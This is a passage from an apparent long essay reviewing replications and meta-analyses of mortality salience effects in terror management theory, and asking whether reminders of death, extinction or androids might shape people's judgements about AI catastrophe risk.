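- **Where to apply the limits on participants.** Klein and colleagues had applied them only in the author-advised laboratories, because many in-house teams had not recorded the necessary information. This amounts to assuming that everyone tested in house was a white, patriotic American. In the author-advised laboratories, only about a third of participants fitted that description.

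These choices give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, but many select the same people as another combination, which leaves 45 different sets of data. For each set, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data were five times as likely if reminders of death do nothing as if they increase worldview defence. Someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at 5/6, or 83%. A factor near 1 means the data barely favour either hypothesis.

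The table gives the results under the choices made in the published article, those made by Chatard and colleagues, and those that Hoogeveen and colleagues thought most sensible. The Bayes factors compare no effect with a positive effect that is the same size in every laboratory.

| Choice of data | Participants | Number | Laboratories | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
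|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published article | All | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.35 |
| Published article | White, US-born | 1,223 | 17 | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) | 4.21 |
| Published article | White, US-born, strongly American | 1,070 | 17 | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21) | 4.50 |
| Chatard and colleagues | All | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.16 |
| Chatard and colleagues | White, US-born | 378 | 7 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 0.95 |
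| Chatard and colleagues | White, US-born, strongly American | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.79 |
| Reanalysis | All | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.33 |
| Reanalysis | White, US-born | 983 | 16 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.12) | 13.99 |
| Reanalysis | White, US-born, strongly American | 272 | 9 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.77 |

The best results for the theory come from the 225 people in the sixth row, but even there the Bayes factor barely favours an effect. Someone who thought an effect was 50% likely before seeing these data would think it about 56% likely afterwards. Chatard and colleagues' significant result is therefore weak evidence for an effect, although the data they chose don't rule out a modest one.

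That estimate is also fragile. The last row of the table covers the same kind of participants in the same kind of laboratory, but includes two laboratories that Chatard and colleagues excluded as too small. Adding these laboratories, with only 47 people between them, lowers the estimated effect from 0.18 to 0.05.

In 43 of the 45 data sets, the Bayes factor favoured no effect, by between 1.3 and 17 to one. The two exceptions favoured an effect by less than 1.7 to one, and both used less than half of the data. Hoogeveen and colleagues also found evidence against real differences between laboratories. There should be some sign that laboratories differ before anyone singles out a few of them, because a search through small groups of laboratories will nearly always turn up a few with the desired result.

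The Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. In their main analysis, they assumed a real effect would be about d = 0.4. When they assumed 0.2 instead, the factor for the published article's full sample fell from about 5.4 to 2.9. Across all the assumptions they tried, 12 of 180 analyses leaned towards an effect. So the project provides good evidence against the medium or large effects that made the theory famous, but much weaker evidence against a very small one.

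I think Chatard and colleagues helped the project by checking the plan. But these data support the effect only if we rely on a few hundred people who were selected after the results were known.

### Smaller replications

The one experiment that Many Labs 4 tested may have been a poor choice. Other teams have tried different essays in other countries and years.

Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated a 2001 study in which people read an essay arguing that humans are fundamentally different from other animals. In the original, people who had written about death thought much more highly of the essay's author than people who had written about another unpleasant topic (d = 1.13), but the two groups had only 20 people in total. The experiment appealed to the Spanish team partly because it didn't rely on American patriotism.

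The participants were 128 psychology students at the University of Barcelona. Each wrote about death or dental pain, filled in a mood questionnaire that also served as a delay, and then rated the supposed author of an essay on six nine-point scales. The average rating was 5.84 among students who wrote about death and 5.67 among those who wrote about dental pain, a difference of d = 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.44).

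This result is much stronger evidence against an effect of the original size than against any effect at all. The data were about 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of roughly the original size. When the researchers assumed that a small effect was more likely than a large one, the ratio fell to 2.6. The journal accepted the article without seeing the results, so it could not have rejected it for a disappointing finding. But the team registered the plan only after analysing the data, so registration could not prevent them from choosing an analysis for its result.

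Reviewers of an earlier version of the paper suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about being unique, or fear death less. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues replied that their students' ratings were very close to the original control group's average of 5.80. Such similar ratings would be surprising if the essay meant something quite different to Spaniards.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad returned to patriotism in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (2022), which reports two preregistered experiments. For the first, they recruited 101 psychology students in Norway in autumn 2015. They registered the plan about two weeks after data collection began, but before looking at any data. The students wrote about death or toothache and spent about five minutes naming the colours of words on a screen. They then rated essays on how Norway should respond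 to terrorism, followed by essays for and against Norway. The researchers calculated patriotism as the Americans had, by subtracting one average from the other. The death group scored 2.3 and the toothache group 2.4.

Support for one's country can be hard to tell apart from hostility to outsiders, which other theories also predict under threat. For the terrorism essays, Sætrevik and Sjåstad therefore chose democratic rights, a value that their participants shared but that had nothing to do with disliking foreigners. Students strongly preferred the essay defending those rights, by 6.7 to 3.7, and reminders of death made no significant difference to this preference.

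An experiment with a hundred people could easily miss a small effect, so the researchers recruited 784 Americans online for the second one, in July 2019. It followed the traditional procedure closely, with 20 questions about mood as the delay. Patriotism averaged 1.15 after the death questions and 1.17 after the toothache ones, a difference of d = 0.01 in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The margin of error on d is about 0.14 either way. The researchers also found that the reminder did not affect conservatives differently from liberals, which counts against the idea that opposite reactions from the two groups cancelled out.

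The groups did differ on one measure, which asked participants to divide an imaginary million-dollar lottery prize among themselves, their relatives, their friends and charity. Sætrevik and Sjåstad had predicted that thoughts of death would make people more generous outside the family, as a way of being remembered, but the death group gave slightly less to friends and charity. The difference was small (d = 0.15) and went in the opposite direction among the Norwegian students, so it is probably noise.

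Sætrevik and Sjåstad mention a few other attempts. In one preregistered experiment, death-related words lowered self-esteem, but the effect appeared only after the team excluded some participants for a reason not in its plan. Another team failed to repeat an earlier mortality salience result. Sætrevik and Sjåstad concluded in 2022 that few, if any, preregistered direct replications with open data had shown a robust effect.

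### Reasons the replications might have failed

Defenders of the theory can say that each of these teams did something wrong. Some of their explanations fit the results much better than others.

**Expertise.** Many Labs 4 was designed to test this explanation, and the laboratories that received expert advice did no better than those that didn't. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have missed some of the experts' detailed knowledge, and that the original authors did not necessarily endorse every decision. But the 1989 bail experiment used a packet of forms and a collection box, and administering written questions probably doesn't take unusual skill. Researchers should be able to repeat a published experiment from its description and a long correspondence with the people who ran it.

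Worldview defence is supposed to appear only after a delay, so a replication might fail if it asked for ratings too soon after a reminder of death. Published studies with longer delays have tended to report larger effects. This explanation is plausible for some procedures, but the mood questionnaire used in Barcelona and in the American online experiment is also the most common delay in the studies that found the effect. The timing is also less well understood than the theory suggests. *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife et al., 2025) found that a reminder brought death-related thoughts to mind more strongly without a delay than with one.

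The political climate may have affected the results of Many Labs 4. Its laboratories collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, a period that included Donald Trump's election and inauguration. At least one of the original authors had said beforehand that they would not run the study at such a time. The concern was sensible, because American students may have felt less proud of their country than usual, and an essay attacking the United States can't threaten the worldview of students who already agree with it. The Ithaca students' liking for the anti-American writer is consistent with this.

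But the strongly American participants showed no clear effect either, though there were too few of them to be sure. Politics also can't easily explain the results from Norway and Barcelona, or the later online experiment, in which participants did prefer the pro-American essay (5.4 to 4.4). Each failure could have its own local cause, but anyone who offers a new cause each time should say in advance where and when the effect will appear.

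Some social psychologists think large replication projects fail partly because participants put in little effort, especially online or when they hardly meet the experimenter. Most multi-site replications in social psychology have failed, including many unrelated to death, so the format could be causing some of the failures. The original findings could also have been wrong.

Researchers usually use a manipulation check to test whether an experiment put people in the intended state of mind. In the online experiment, Sætrevik and Sjåstad read every answer and found that 98% were relevant, so participants had at least followed the instructions. It is harder to say whether the questions affected them. In Norway, the researchers timed responses to death-related words and recorded heart rates, and neither measure differed significantly between the groups.

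That could mean that the reminder was too weak, but Rosenblatt and colleagues also found no change in mood or physical arousal in the bail experiments, and they counted this in the theory's favour. If the effect can appear in calm participants, their calm cannot explain why a replication failed. Supporters who think the reminders in the replications were too weak need to say what measurement would have shown that they were strong enough.

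All these defences also weaken the case for applying the theory to AI. If they are right, the effect is real but appears only with expert preparation, a suitable delay, the right political mood and an attentive participant. People who read about AI catastrophe on their phones rarely meet those conditions. Mortality salience can explain their reactions only if the effect also occurs in ordinary life, and the replications give little reason to expect that it does.

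The published successes still need explaining. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold for significance, a simple two-group experiment needs roughly

participants per group ≈ 16 / d²

A study needs about 490 people per group to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.18, the most favourable estimate in the table. Sætrevik and Sjåstad calculated that their online sample had more than 17 times as many people per group as a typical mortality salience study, which puts the typical group at about 23 people. A study that small would detect an effect of 0.18 less than one time in ten. Hoogeveen and colleagues conclude that if the effect is this small, the whole field's past experiments are uninformative. Researchers could hardly have found it hundreds of times unless they had also run thousands of studies that failed, or analysed their data in ways that made success more likely.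 *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, a review of up to 825 studies, looks for signs of this in the published results.

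## What is left after correcting for unpublished failures?

For years the standard estimate of how strongly reminders of death affect people came from *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (2010), a meta-analysis in which Burke, Martens and Faucher averaged the results of 277 experiments. The average effect was r = .35, with a 95% confidence interval from .32 to .37. That is a d of about 0.75, so the average person who had thought about death would show more of the predicted reaction than 77% of the control group. According to Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues, Burke's team found no sign that missing studies had inflated the average.

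An effect of d = 0.75 would be large enough to matter for AI risk estimates. If people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of that size would shift the average estimate by 15 points. Later analyses have reduced the 0.75 considerably, although the size of the reduction varies between them.

### How missing studies inflate an average

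Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't write up an experiment that found nothing. A meta-analysis of published studies therefore leaves out many null results. This publication bias distorts the estimate most when studies are small, because a small study of a weak effect can reach statistical significance only by overestimating it.

Suppose that every experiment has 28 people per group, which is about the average in this field, and that journals publish only significant results in the predicted direction. The difference between the groups then has to reach about d = 0.54 to be published, whatever the true effect is. The published results will average about 0.64 if reminders of death have no effect, 0.66 if the true effect is 0.2, and 0.70 if it is 0.37. Someone who read only the journals could hardly tell these cases apart. Real journals publish some failures, and some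 experiments are larger, so the actual distortion should be less extreme.

Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues found traces of such selection in Burke's data. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, and results clustered just past the threshold for significance. Their correction reduced the average to r = .22, with an interval from .14 to .30. They acknowledged that small studies can report larger effects without such selection, for example if researchers recruit fewer people when they expect a strong effect. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which Burke co-wrote, cites another reanalysis of his data that estimated the true effect at d = 0.32 with a conservative correction and 0.61 with a more liberal one.

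The success rate is also suspiciously high. Ulrich Schimmack, a University of Toronto psychologist who helped develop one of the methods for detecting publication bias, used another team's coding of the main test in each published study and found that 95% of these tests were significant. He reports this in *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* on the blog Replicability-Index. Even if Burke's estimate of 0.75 were right, about one in five experiments with 28 people per group would fail to reach significance. That is far more failures than the published record contains, and a smaller effect would produce even more.

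### What each method found

Nobody knows how many failed experiments are missing, so researchers correcting for them have to infer the number from published results. In *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues applied several correction methods to this literature, using between 643 and 825 studies depending on the analysis.

A selection model estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published than significant ones, then works out what average effect would have produced the published results given that difference. It assumes that the true effects of different experiments follow a bell curve. With this model, Chen and colleagues obtained an average effect of g = 0.36 (r = .18).

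Another approach uses the standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move a study's result. Small studies have large standard errors. If they report bigger effects only because their failures stay unpublished, researchers can fit a line through all the results,

reported effect = a + b × standard error

and extend it to an imaginary study so large that its standard error is zero. The value a is then the corrected effect. It came out at −0.11, slightly in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. A variant that uses the square of the standard error gave 0.25, but by convention researchers use it only when the first version finds a positive effect.

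P-curve analysis uses only the p-values of significant published results. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Without a real effect, significant p-values are as likely to fall between .04 and .05 as between .00 and .01, while real effects produce more of the very small values. Chen and colleagues found more small p-values than would be expected if there were no real effects, which is evidence that at least some effects are real. But the pattern implied an average power of only 25%, meaning that if the researchers repeated their successful experiments exactly, with new participants, about one in four would succeed again.

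Z-curve, the method Schimmack helped develop, converts each result into a z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence. The threshold for significance is 1.96. Studies with 80% power would produce scores clustered around 2.8, but the scores in this literature cluster just above 1.96 and quickly become less common at higher values. Unlike p-curve, z-curve allows power to differ between studies. It also estimates the average power of all the experiments researchers ran, including unpublished ones. According to Replicability-Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, Chen and colleagues added the z-curve analysis after Schimmack posted his own z-curve of their data on Twitter.

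| Method | What it estimates | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | Average effect in all studies | g = 0.36 |
| Regression on standard error | Effect in a study with no sampling error | g = −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) |
| Regression on squared standard error | Effect in a study with no sampling error | g = 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |
| P-curve | Average power of significant studies | 25% (21% to 29%) |
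| Z-curve | Average power of significant studies | 19% (12% to 26%) |
| Z-curve | Average power of all studies, published or not | 8% (5% to 17%) |

Chen and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to differences in the methods' procedures and philosophy. They concluded that some studies reflect real effects, but that the effects vary greatly, most studies have too little statistical power, and many findings may be spurious. They advised future replicators to assume an effect of r = .18 and to strictly follow expert guidance on the procedure.

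Some of these results are compatible. If most of the experiments had no effect and a minority had a real one, the average effect could be near zero while some of the significant studies had a fair chance of replicating. But that can't explain why two methods of estimating the average effect gave results almost half a standard deviation apart.

### Two sets of data

Schimmack's explanation is that Chen and colleagues used different data for different methods. *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (Replicability-Index, 2025) points out that they used one set of effect sizes for the selection model and the regressions, and a separately coded set of test results for p-curve and z-curve. The first set contains many more studies with very strong evidence.

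Schimmack first thought those studies might be worth following up. In Replicability-Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, he instead blames a coding error, saying that Chen and colleagues entered F values as if they were t values. Researchers can report a comparison of two groups as either statistic, and F is the square of t. With 28 people per group, a t of 3 means a d of 0.80. The same result reported as F = 9 but entered as t = 9 would give a d of 2.4. Mistakes like this would raise the average and make effects seem to vary far more than they do.

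When Schimmack converted the other set of data into effect sizes, the methods largely agreed. The selection model gave d = 0.17, the regression 0.05 and z-curve 0.12, with little variation between studies. The data are public, so anyone can check his account. If he is right, the recommended r = .18 is at least twice as large as it should be, because even the largest of these estimates, d = 0.17, corresponds to an r of about .08.

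### Effects in the wrong direction

Schimmack also objects to how the selection model handles variation, and this objection would hold even without the coding error. The model estimated that the true effects had an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.72. If the true effects followed a bell curve, 95% of them would lie between −1.05 and 1.77, and about 31% would be below zero, meaning that thinking about death had the opposite of the predicted effect in those experiments.

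Only about 2% of the estimates in the data are negative. In *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False*, published on Replicability-Index in July 2026, Schimmack asks whether researchers suppressed the other negative estimates that the model predicts, or whether these are "phantom effects" that exist only because the model assumes a bell curve. He favours the second explanation. Elsewhere he suggests that researchers who got a significant result in the wrong direction would probably have changed their prediction to match it, which is easy with such a flexible theory.

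To show how much the average depends on these missing results, Schimmack let the selection model treat negative results as harder to publish than positive but nonsignificant ones. The average changed from 0.35 to −0.34, as Replicability-Index's *To Model or Not to Model Nonsignificant Results in Meta-Analyses?* reports. He doesn't believe the negative figure either. An estimate that changes sign after one reasonable adjustment is a poor basis for planning experiments.

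To illustrate a statistical point, his July post corrects for publication bias in a set of effect sizes that he says is miscoded. The resulting mean of 0.52 and median of 0.34 should therefore be treated with caution, although they look much more favourable to the theory than 0.12. He also corrected a companion post, Replicability-Index's *Modeling Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses*, on 14 July 2026, because an error in his simulation had led him to claim that assuming a bell curve also biases the ordinary average used in meta-analysis. In the corrected simulation, only the selection model's average was biased, so his criticism of Chen and colleagues' main estimate still holds.

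### Could every result be a false positive?

Schimmack claims that more than 800 significant results do not rule out the possibility that reminders of death never had any effect. The claim rests on the last row of the table above, where the interval for the average power of all studies runs from 5% to 17%. The low end is the share of experiments that would reach significance by chance if there were no effect.

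Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, convert this power into the largest share of significant results that could be false positives, with a formula published by Sorić in 1989:

maximum share of false positives = (1 / average power − 1) × 0.05 / 0.95

At 17% power the share is 26%, and at 5% it is 100%. Their best estimate is 58%, but they warn against concluding that the other 42% of findings must be real, because the interval is so wide. The upper limit was 21% in an analysis of medical research and 30% in one of research on emotion, so the method does not give high figures for every field.

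Soto and Schimmack also estimate that power was between 12% and 26% for the significant studies alone, and they accept that this is too high for every effect to be zero. This estimate is probably the better guide, since it describes studies that exist, while the 8% depends on guesses about experiments nobody has seen. The 8% also implies an implausible number of experiments. If only 8% of experiments reached significance and journals printed only those, 825 significant results would require about 10,000 experiments. If there were no effect at all, they would require more than 16,000.

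Researchers almost certainly did not run that many experiments. Flexible analysis could have produced as many successes from far fewer, and Soto and Schimmack note that z-curve assumes no flexible analysis took place. The implausibility of thousands of missing experiments is therefore a reason not to take the 8% figure literally, but it does not show that the theory is right.

A more basic objection from critics is that a finished study has already succeeded or failed, so it no longer has a chance of succeeding. Chen and colleagues mention this objection as a reason for caution about z-curve. Soto and Schimmack reply that a coin that has landed heads is no longer uncertain, but we can still estimate from a long series of tosses how often such coins would land heads if tossed again. Their answer seems right, as long as the estimate refers to exact repetitions with new participants. Replications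 in another country or decade might succeed less often.

Both sides of the dispute put the average power of the significant studies at around a fifth to a quarter, and both think publication bias and small samples have produced many inflated or false findings. They disagree about what to infer from the rest. Chen and colleagues say there "must be some nonzero underlying effects". Schimmack replies that this is of little use when nobody can say which effects they are. He identifies 15 results with z-scores above 6, which are too strong to be flukes, but says they could come from calculation errors or fraud rather than real effects.

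Chen and colleagues also saw some improvement in studies published after psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011. But Schimmack could not rule out that all the significant results in studies from after 2015 were false positives. Samples had grown, but newer studies did not provide stronger evidence than older ones once he accounted for sample size.

### How many people an experiment on AI would need

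Anyone who wants to test whether thoughts of death affect judgements about AI has to choose an effect size to plan for. The recommended r = .18 is easy to confuse with a d of 0.18, but it is about twice as large:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.36 / √(1 − 0.0324) ≈ 0.37

For two groups of n people each, the expected z-score is about d × √(n / 2). With 28 people per group and a d of 0.37, that is 0.37 × √14, or about 1.4, so a typical experiment would fall short of the 1.96 needed for significance. After a small adjustment for sample size, the power, or chance of a significant result, is 27%. The table compares this with Burke's estimate and with the two larger of Schimmack's three estimates from the second set of data.

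| True effect | Power with 28 per group | Power with 200 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.75 (Burke, r = .35) | 79% | over 99% | 29 |
| d = 0.37 (Chen, r = .18) | 27% | 95% | 120 |
| d = 0.17 (Schimmack, selection model) | 10% | 40% | 550 |
| d = 0.12 (Schimmack, z-curve) | 7% | 22% | 1,100 |

The first row helps explain how the field went wrong. A psychologist who trusted the published average would have thought 28 people per group was enough, but if the true effect is 0.37, nearly three in four experiments of that size should fail to detect it.

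Chen and colleagues suggested 200 people per group for future studies. Schimmack thinks that even a study of two such groups, with 400 participants, would have less than a 50% chance of success, and the last two rows support this if his estimates are right. The large replications also favour the lower rows, since Many Labs 4 put the effect at no more than about 0.17. *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain* (Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues, 2025), a narrower meta-analysis, falls in between. It averaged 70 studies of consumer behaviour, such as buying brands or donating money, and found an effect of g = 0.21, though individual outcomes were inconsistent.

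These numbers apply only if a reminder of death moves everyone's view of AI in the same direction. The theory predicts that the direction will depend on what people believe, and the evidence for that kind of prediction is weaker still. Schindler and colleagues examined experiments in which psychologists reminded people of death and also brought a particular norm to mind, such as tolerance or pacifism. The reminder should push people towards whichever norm is on their minds. In one experiment, the reminder raised the bail that participants set for a woman accused of prostitution only if they had first been thinking about security and conservatism.

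If this worked reliably, we could use it to predict how a reader would respond to a warning about AI. An article that emphasized scientific progress might make frightened readers more optimistic, while one about protecting children might make them more cautious. Across 64 results, the average effect was g = 0.34. After Schindler and colleagues corrected for publication bias in several ways, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. They called for large preregistered experiments and a more specific theory of when the effect should appear.

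An experiment on AI would therefore have to compare how people with different worldviews respond. Suppose half of the participants have faith in technological progress and only they react to the reminder. To show that they react differently from everyone else, a researcher has to estimate the effect in each half and subtract one from the other. This takes about four times as many people as testing one effect in the whole sample. For 80% power, the experiment would need about 950 participants if the effect in the reacting half is 0.37, about 4,400 if it is 0.17, and about 8,900 if it is 0.12. Asking some people immediately and others after a delay, as the theory requires, would double these numbers.

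An online survey could recruit that many people, but the researcher should first decide whether an effect that small would matter. If people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of d = 0.37 would shift the average by about 7 points. Effects of the size Schimmack estimates would shift it by 2 or 3 points, which could not explain why one person puts the chance at 1% and another at 50%.

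## Do thoughts of extinction, or of AI, work like thoughts of death?

Most of the experiments behind these estimates asked people to imagine their own death. A warning about AI catastrophe prompts them to imagine everyone's death, caused by a machine. Either difference might change how they react. Psychologists have tested both, mostly in small experiments, using films about the apocalypse and pictures of androids. They have also run a much larger test of how an ordinary reminder of death works, and its result contradicts part of the theory.

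### The first few minutes after a reminder

Defenders of the theory attribute the delay before worldview defence to "suppression and rebound". They say people push the thought of death away until they turn to another task, and then it comes back and makes them defend their worldview. If so, death-thought accessibility should be low immediately after a reminder of death and higher a few minutes later.

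In 2012 Trafimow and Hughes found the opposite in five experiments. Death-related words came to mind most easily straight away. In the last experiment they tried to imitate suppression by telling some participants to watch for thoughts of death and avoid them. According to *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?* (Leung, Chew and Caltabiano, 2024), this made death thoughts more accessible.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the third of these experiments in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. Students took part online, with no experimenter present, and wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read a news article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions on it.

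The word task had two versions. In the original, participants made five words out of a string of letters. In the other, which is more common in this field, they completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words about death, such as "skull" or "grave". The researchers removed people who had heard of the theory, ignored the instructions, skipped questions or finished in under five minutes. That left about 3,400 of the 4,641 participants (3,447 in the article's abstract, 3,415 in its results).

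The table shows differences in the average number of death-related words per person.

| Comparison | Making words from letters | Completing fragments (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about death, compared with dental pain | 0.06 more | 0.17 more (0.06 to 0.29) |
| Wrote about death and then read the article, compared with no delay | 0.11 fewer | 0.20 fewer (0.08 to 0.31) |

The reminder brought death to mind only slightly. A difference of 0.17 is about one extra death-related word for every six people. The standard deviation on the fragments was around one word within most laboratories, so the effect is also roughly d = 0.17.

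The death group's lead was even smaller after the delay, although this is when worldview defence should appear. If reading the hotel article made no difference to people who had written about dental pain, the death group was ahead on the fragments by about 0.17 + 0.10 = 0.27 words straight after the reminder and by 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07 words after the article. The same calculation for the other task gives a lead of almost zero after the article.

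Results differed between laboratories by more than chance would explain, so these averages may not hold everywhere. The laboratories collected their data over about a year from spring 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rife and colleagues think the pandemic may have exaggerated the effects, because death was already on people's minds. I think it could equally have hidden part of them, because the students writing about dental pain were living through it too.

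Researchers often find that a reminder of death affects worldview defence after a delay but not immediately. To explain the delay, they added an assumption after seeing the results: people suppress thoughts of death, which later rebound. In a commentary, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, Trafimow argues that if death thoughts cause worldview defence and are most accessible right after the reminder, the defence should be strongest then too. Ignoring this contradiction, Trafimow writes, "trends toward degenerative science", meaning research that keeps adjusting a theory to fit old results and no longer predicts new ones.

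The theory's defenders do not appear to have replied to either article, but some older evidence supports them. A 2015 meta-analysis by Steinman and Updegraff found that death thoughts were more accessible in studies with longer delays. In 2024, Leung and colleagues called the delayed rebound more robust and better documented than Trafimow and Hughes's result, which nobody had yet replicated. The 22 laboratories have since replicated it. They also found no consistent relationship between the time participants spent on the article and the number of death-related words they produced. I give this evidence more weight than the meta-analysis, because the researchers fixed their main analyses in advance and the result could not be due to publication bias.

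A supporter could also give up suppression but keep the delay. Immediately after writing about death, people may complete COFF\_\_ as "coffin" because they are still consciously thinking about coffins, and the word task doesn't distinguish conscious thoughts from unconscious ones. Worldview defence is supposed to require thoughts that are accessible but not conscious, so it might still appear only after people's attention moves on. This version fits the data better, but it requires the small difference that remains after the delay, about one extra death-related word for every fourteen people, to change how people judge politicians, criminals and foreigners.

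Rife and colleagues consider the more mundane explanation that writing about any subject makes related words easier to find. Someone who has just described a holiday would probably be quicker to think of "beach". They suggest comparing death with other subjects and repeating the classic experiments without a delay. If death has no stronger effect than other subjects, and worldview defence still fails to appear, there would be little reason to think that thoughts of death affect people in a special way. They also suggest that the usual reminders of death may be too weak, which would reconcile their own success with the failure of Many Labs 4.

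An article about AI catastrophe might be a stronger reminder of death than two written answers, since it can return to the subject on every page. But readers also judge the argument as they read. Death is most on their minds then, according to these data, although under the theory they should be suppressing thoughts of it.

### Films about the end of the world

Human extinction would end most of what gives people symbolic immortality. Thinking about extinction might make people defend their worldview more fiercely, or make defending it seem pointless.

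Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, tested this by showing participants an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video. They also manipulated mortality salience, so they could compare each video's effect with and without a reminder of the viewer's own death. The destructive video helps separate the effect of seeing humanity end from the effect of seeing violence and ruin.

The apocalyptic video reduced worldview defence, even though death thoughts were most accessible among people who watched it and were also thinking about their own death. If thoughts of extinction worked like a stronger reminder of ordinary mortality, these people should have defended their worldview most. Rihs and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of symbolic immortality. On their account, people defend their culture because it will outlast them, and they have less reason to defend it when they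 imagine a future in which it does not.

This is one study, and its main result depends on a combination of two factors, which takes far more people to test reliably than a single effect. The opposite result would also have fit the theory. Rihs and colleagues begin with both possibilities, that extinction threatens culture and so should act like a reminder of death, and that it undermines the immortality culture offers. They also treat the rise in death thoughts as a sign of stronger proximal defences, but these defences are supposed to push such thoughts away, so a rise might equally mean that the defences had failed.

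Other explanations don't involve immortality. A threat to all of humanity may briefly make the differences between groups look unimportant. People may also be too absorbed by an alarming film to care much about someone else's opinions. An experiment could separate these from the immortality explanation by describing an extinction after which some human culture survives, for example in a library that another species will find. If Rihs and colleagues are right, that should restore some of the worldview defence.

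The result from Rihs and colleagues fits well with earlier experiments by Lifshin and colleagues, in which thinking about symbolic immortality made people more resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity. But Lifshin and colleagues measured whether people accepted the forecast, while Rihs and colleagues measured how people treated their worldview after imagining the event. Readers who reject a forecast of extinction can still hope that their work will be remembered, while those who accept it lose that hope and may become less attached to the beliefs that supported it.

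This would mean that warnings about AI do not always drive opposing camps further apart. An engineer who trusts technology and an activist who distrusts it might both become less defensive if they vividly imagined a world without people. But an apocalyptic film can move viewers who do not believe that anything like it will happen, whereas AI researchers mean their forecasts to be believed. It is unclear whether the video's effect came from imagining extinction, or whether it would be stronger if viewers really believed extinction was coming.

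### Danger to oneself and danger to everyone

Research on real dangers also compares threats to one person with threats to a whole society. *Psychological and cultural effects of different kinds of danger* (Fog, 2024) examined 37 indicators of how people and cultures respond to danger, using two waves of the World Values Survey with 173,000 respondents in 79 countries. Collective dangers were associated with more authoritarianism, nationalism, religiosity and intolerance. For many of these indicators, individual dangers showed no such association or the opposite one. Infectious disease made little or no difference.

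Fog says that this does not fit terror management theory. If fear of death makes people cling to their culture, a danger that could kill them personally should have that effect whether or not it also threatens their neighbours. He prefers regality theory, a theory from evolutionary psychology that people want strong leaders and strict discipline when their group is in danger. On this view, someone who believes AI threatens everyone should react more as they would to a war than to a cancer diagnosis.

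However, these are correlations. Dangerous countries differ from safe ones in wealth, history and government, any of which could affect how nationalistic or religious people are. Living with danger is also different from thinking about death, since people can get used to a risk and stop noticing it. So the survey is only indirect evidence against a theory about the effects of thinking about death. It is most useful here as a reason not to assume that all frightening subjects affect people in the same way.

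Fog's results also seem to conflict with those of Rihs and colleagues. In Fog's work, collective danger was associated with stronger attachment to the group, while the apocalyptic video used by Rihs and colleagues weakened it. This may be because people can still save a nation at war, while extinction would leave nothing to save. People could see AI catastrophe either way. Someone who thinks governments can prevent it may look for a strong leader, while someone who thinks it is inevitable may see no point in defending anything.

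A pandemic threatens both a person and their society, so it is a closer comparison to extinction than a threat to either alone. Leung and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which thinking about Ebola, AIDS or swine flu brought more death-related words to mind. In another experiment, people who were led to believe COVID-19 was incurable showed more bias towards their own group. Experiments on war and terrorism had produced mixed results, with several failures.

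In their first study, Leung and colleagues asked people to write about one of four subjects: their own death, catching a severe and highly contagious new flu, catching a mild flu that did not spread easily, or dental pain. Participants in the flu groups first read an invented announcement from the World Health Organization. The researchers also measured anxiety about health, since someone may dread a pandemic because they fear pain or disability, without thinking much about death.

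Neither the subject nor the delay had a significant effect on death thoughts. The study could have missed a small effect, because the researchers had planned for a medium-sized one and had only 203 people left after removing 246 for copying text from the internet or giving careless answers. Writing about one's own death didn't have a significant effect either, so the study can't show that pandemics are weaker reminders than death itself.

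The second study, with 163 people, measured how fast participants recognised words on a screen. Those who had thought about a pandemic apparently recognised death-related words faster than those who had written about their own death or dental pain, but they also recognised positive words faster. Perhaps thinking about the pandemic made them look for comfort as well as think about death, or it may just have made them more alert. Researchers who tested AI warnings with only death-related words could not rule out alertness, and might mistake it for fear of dying.

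### Androids

Some experiments have looked for a link between death and machines themselves. They began with the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 idea that robots become more appealing as they look more human, until they are almost lifelike and suddenly seem eerie. Mori compared the feeling to seeing a corpse or a zombie. In *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* (2005), MacDorman proposed that such robots are eerie because they remind people of death. If so, looking at one should produce worldview defence.

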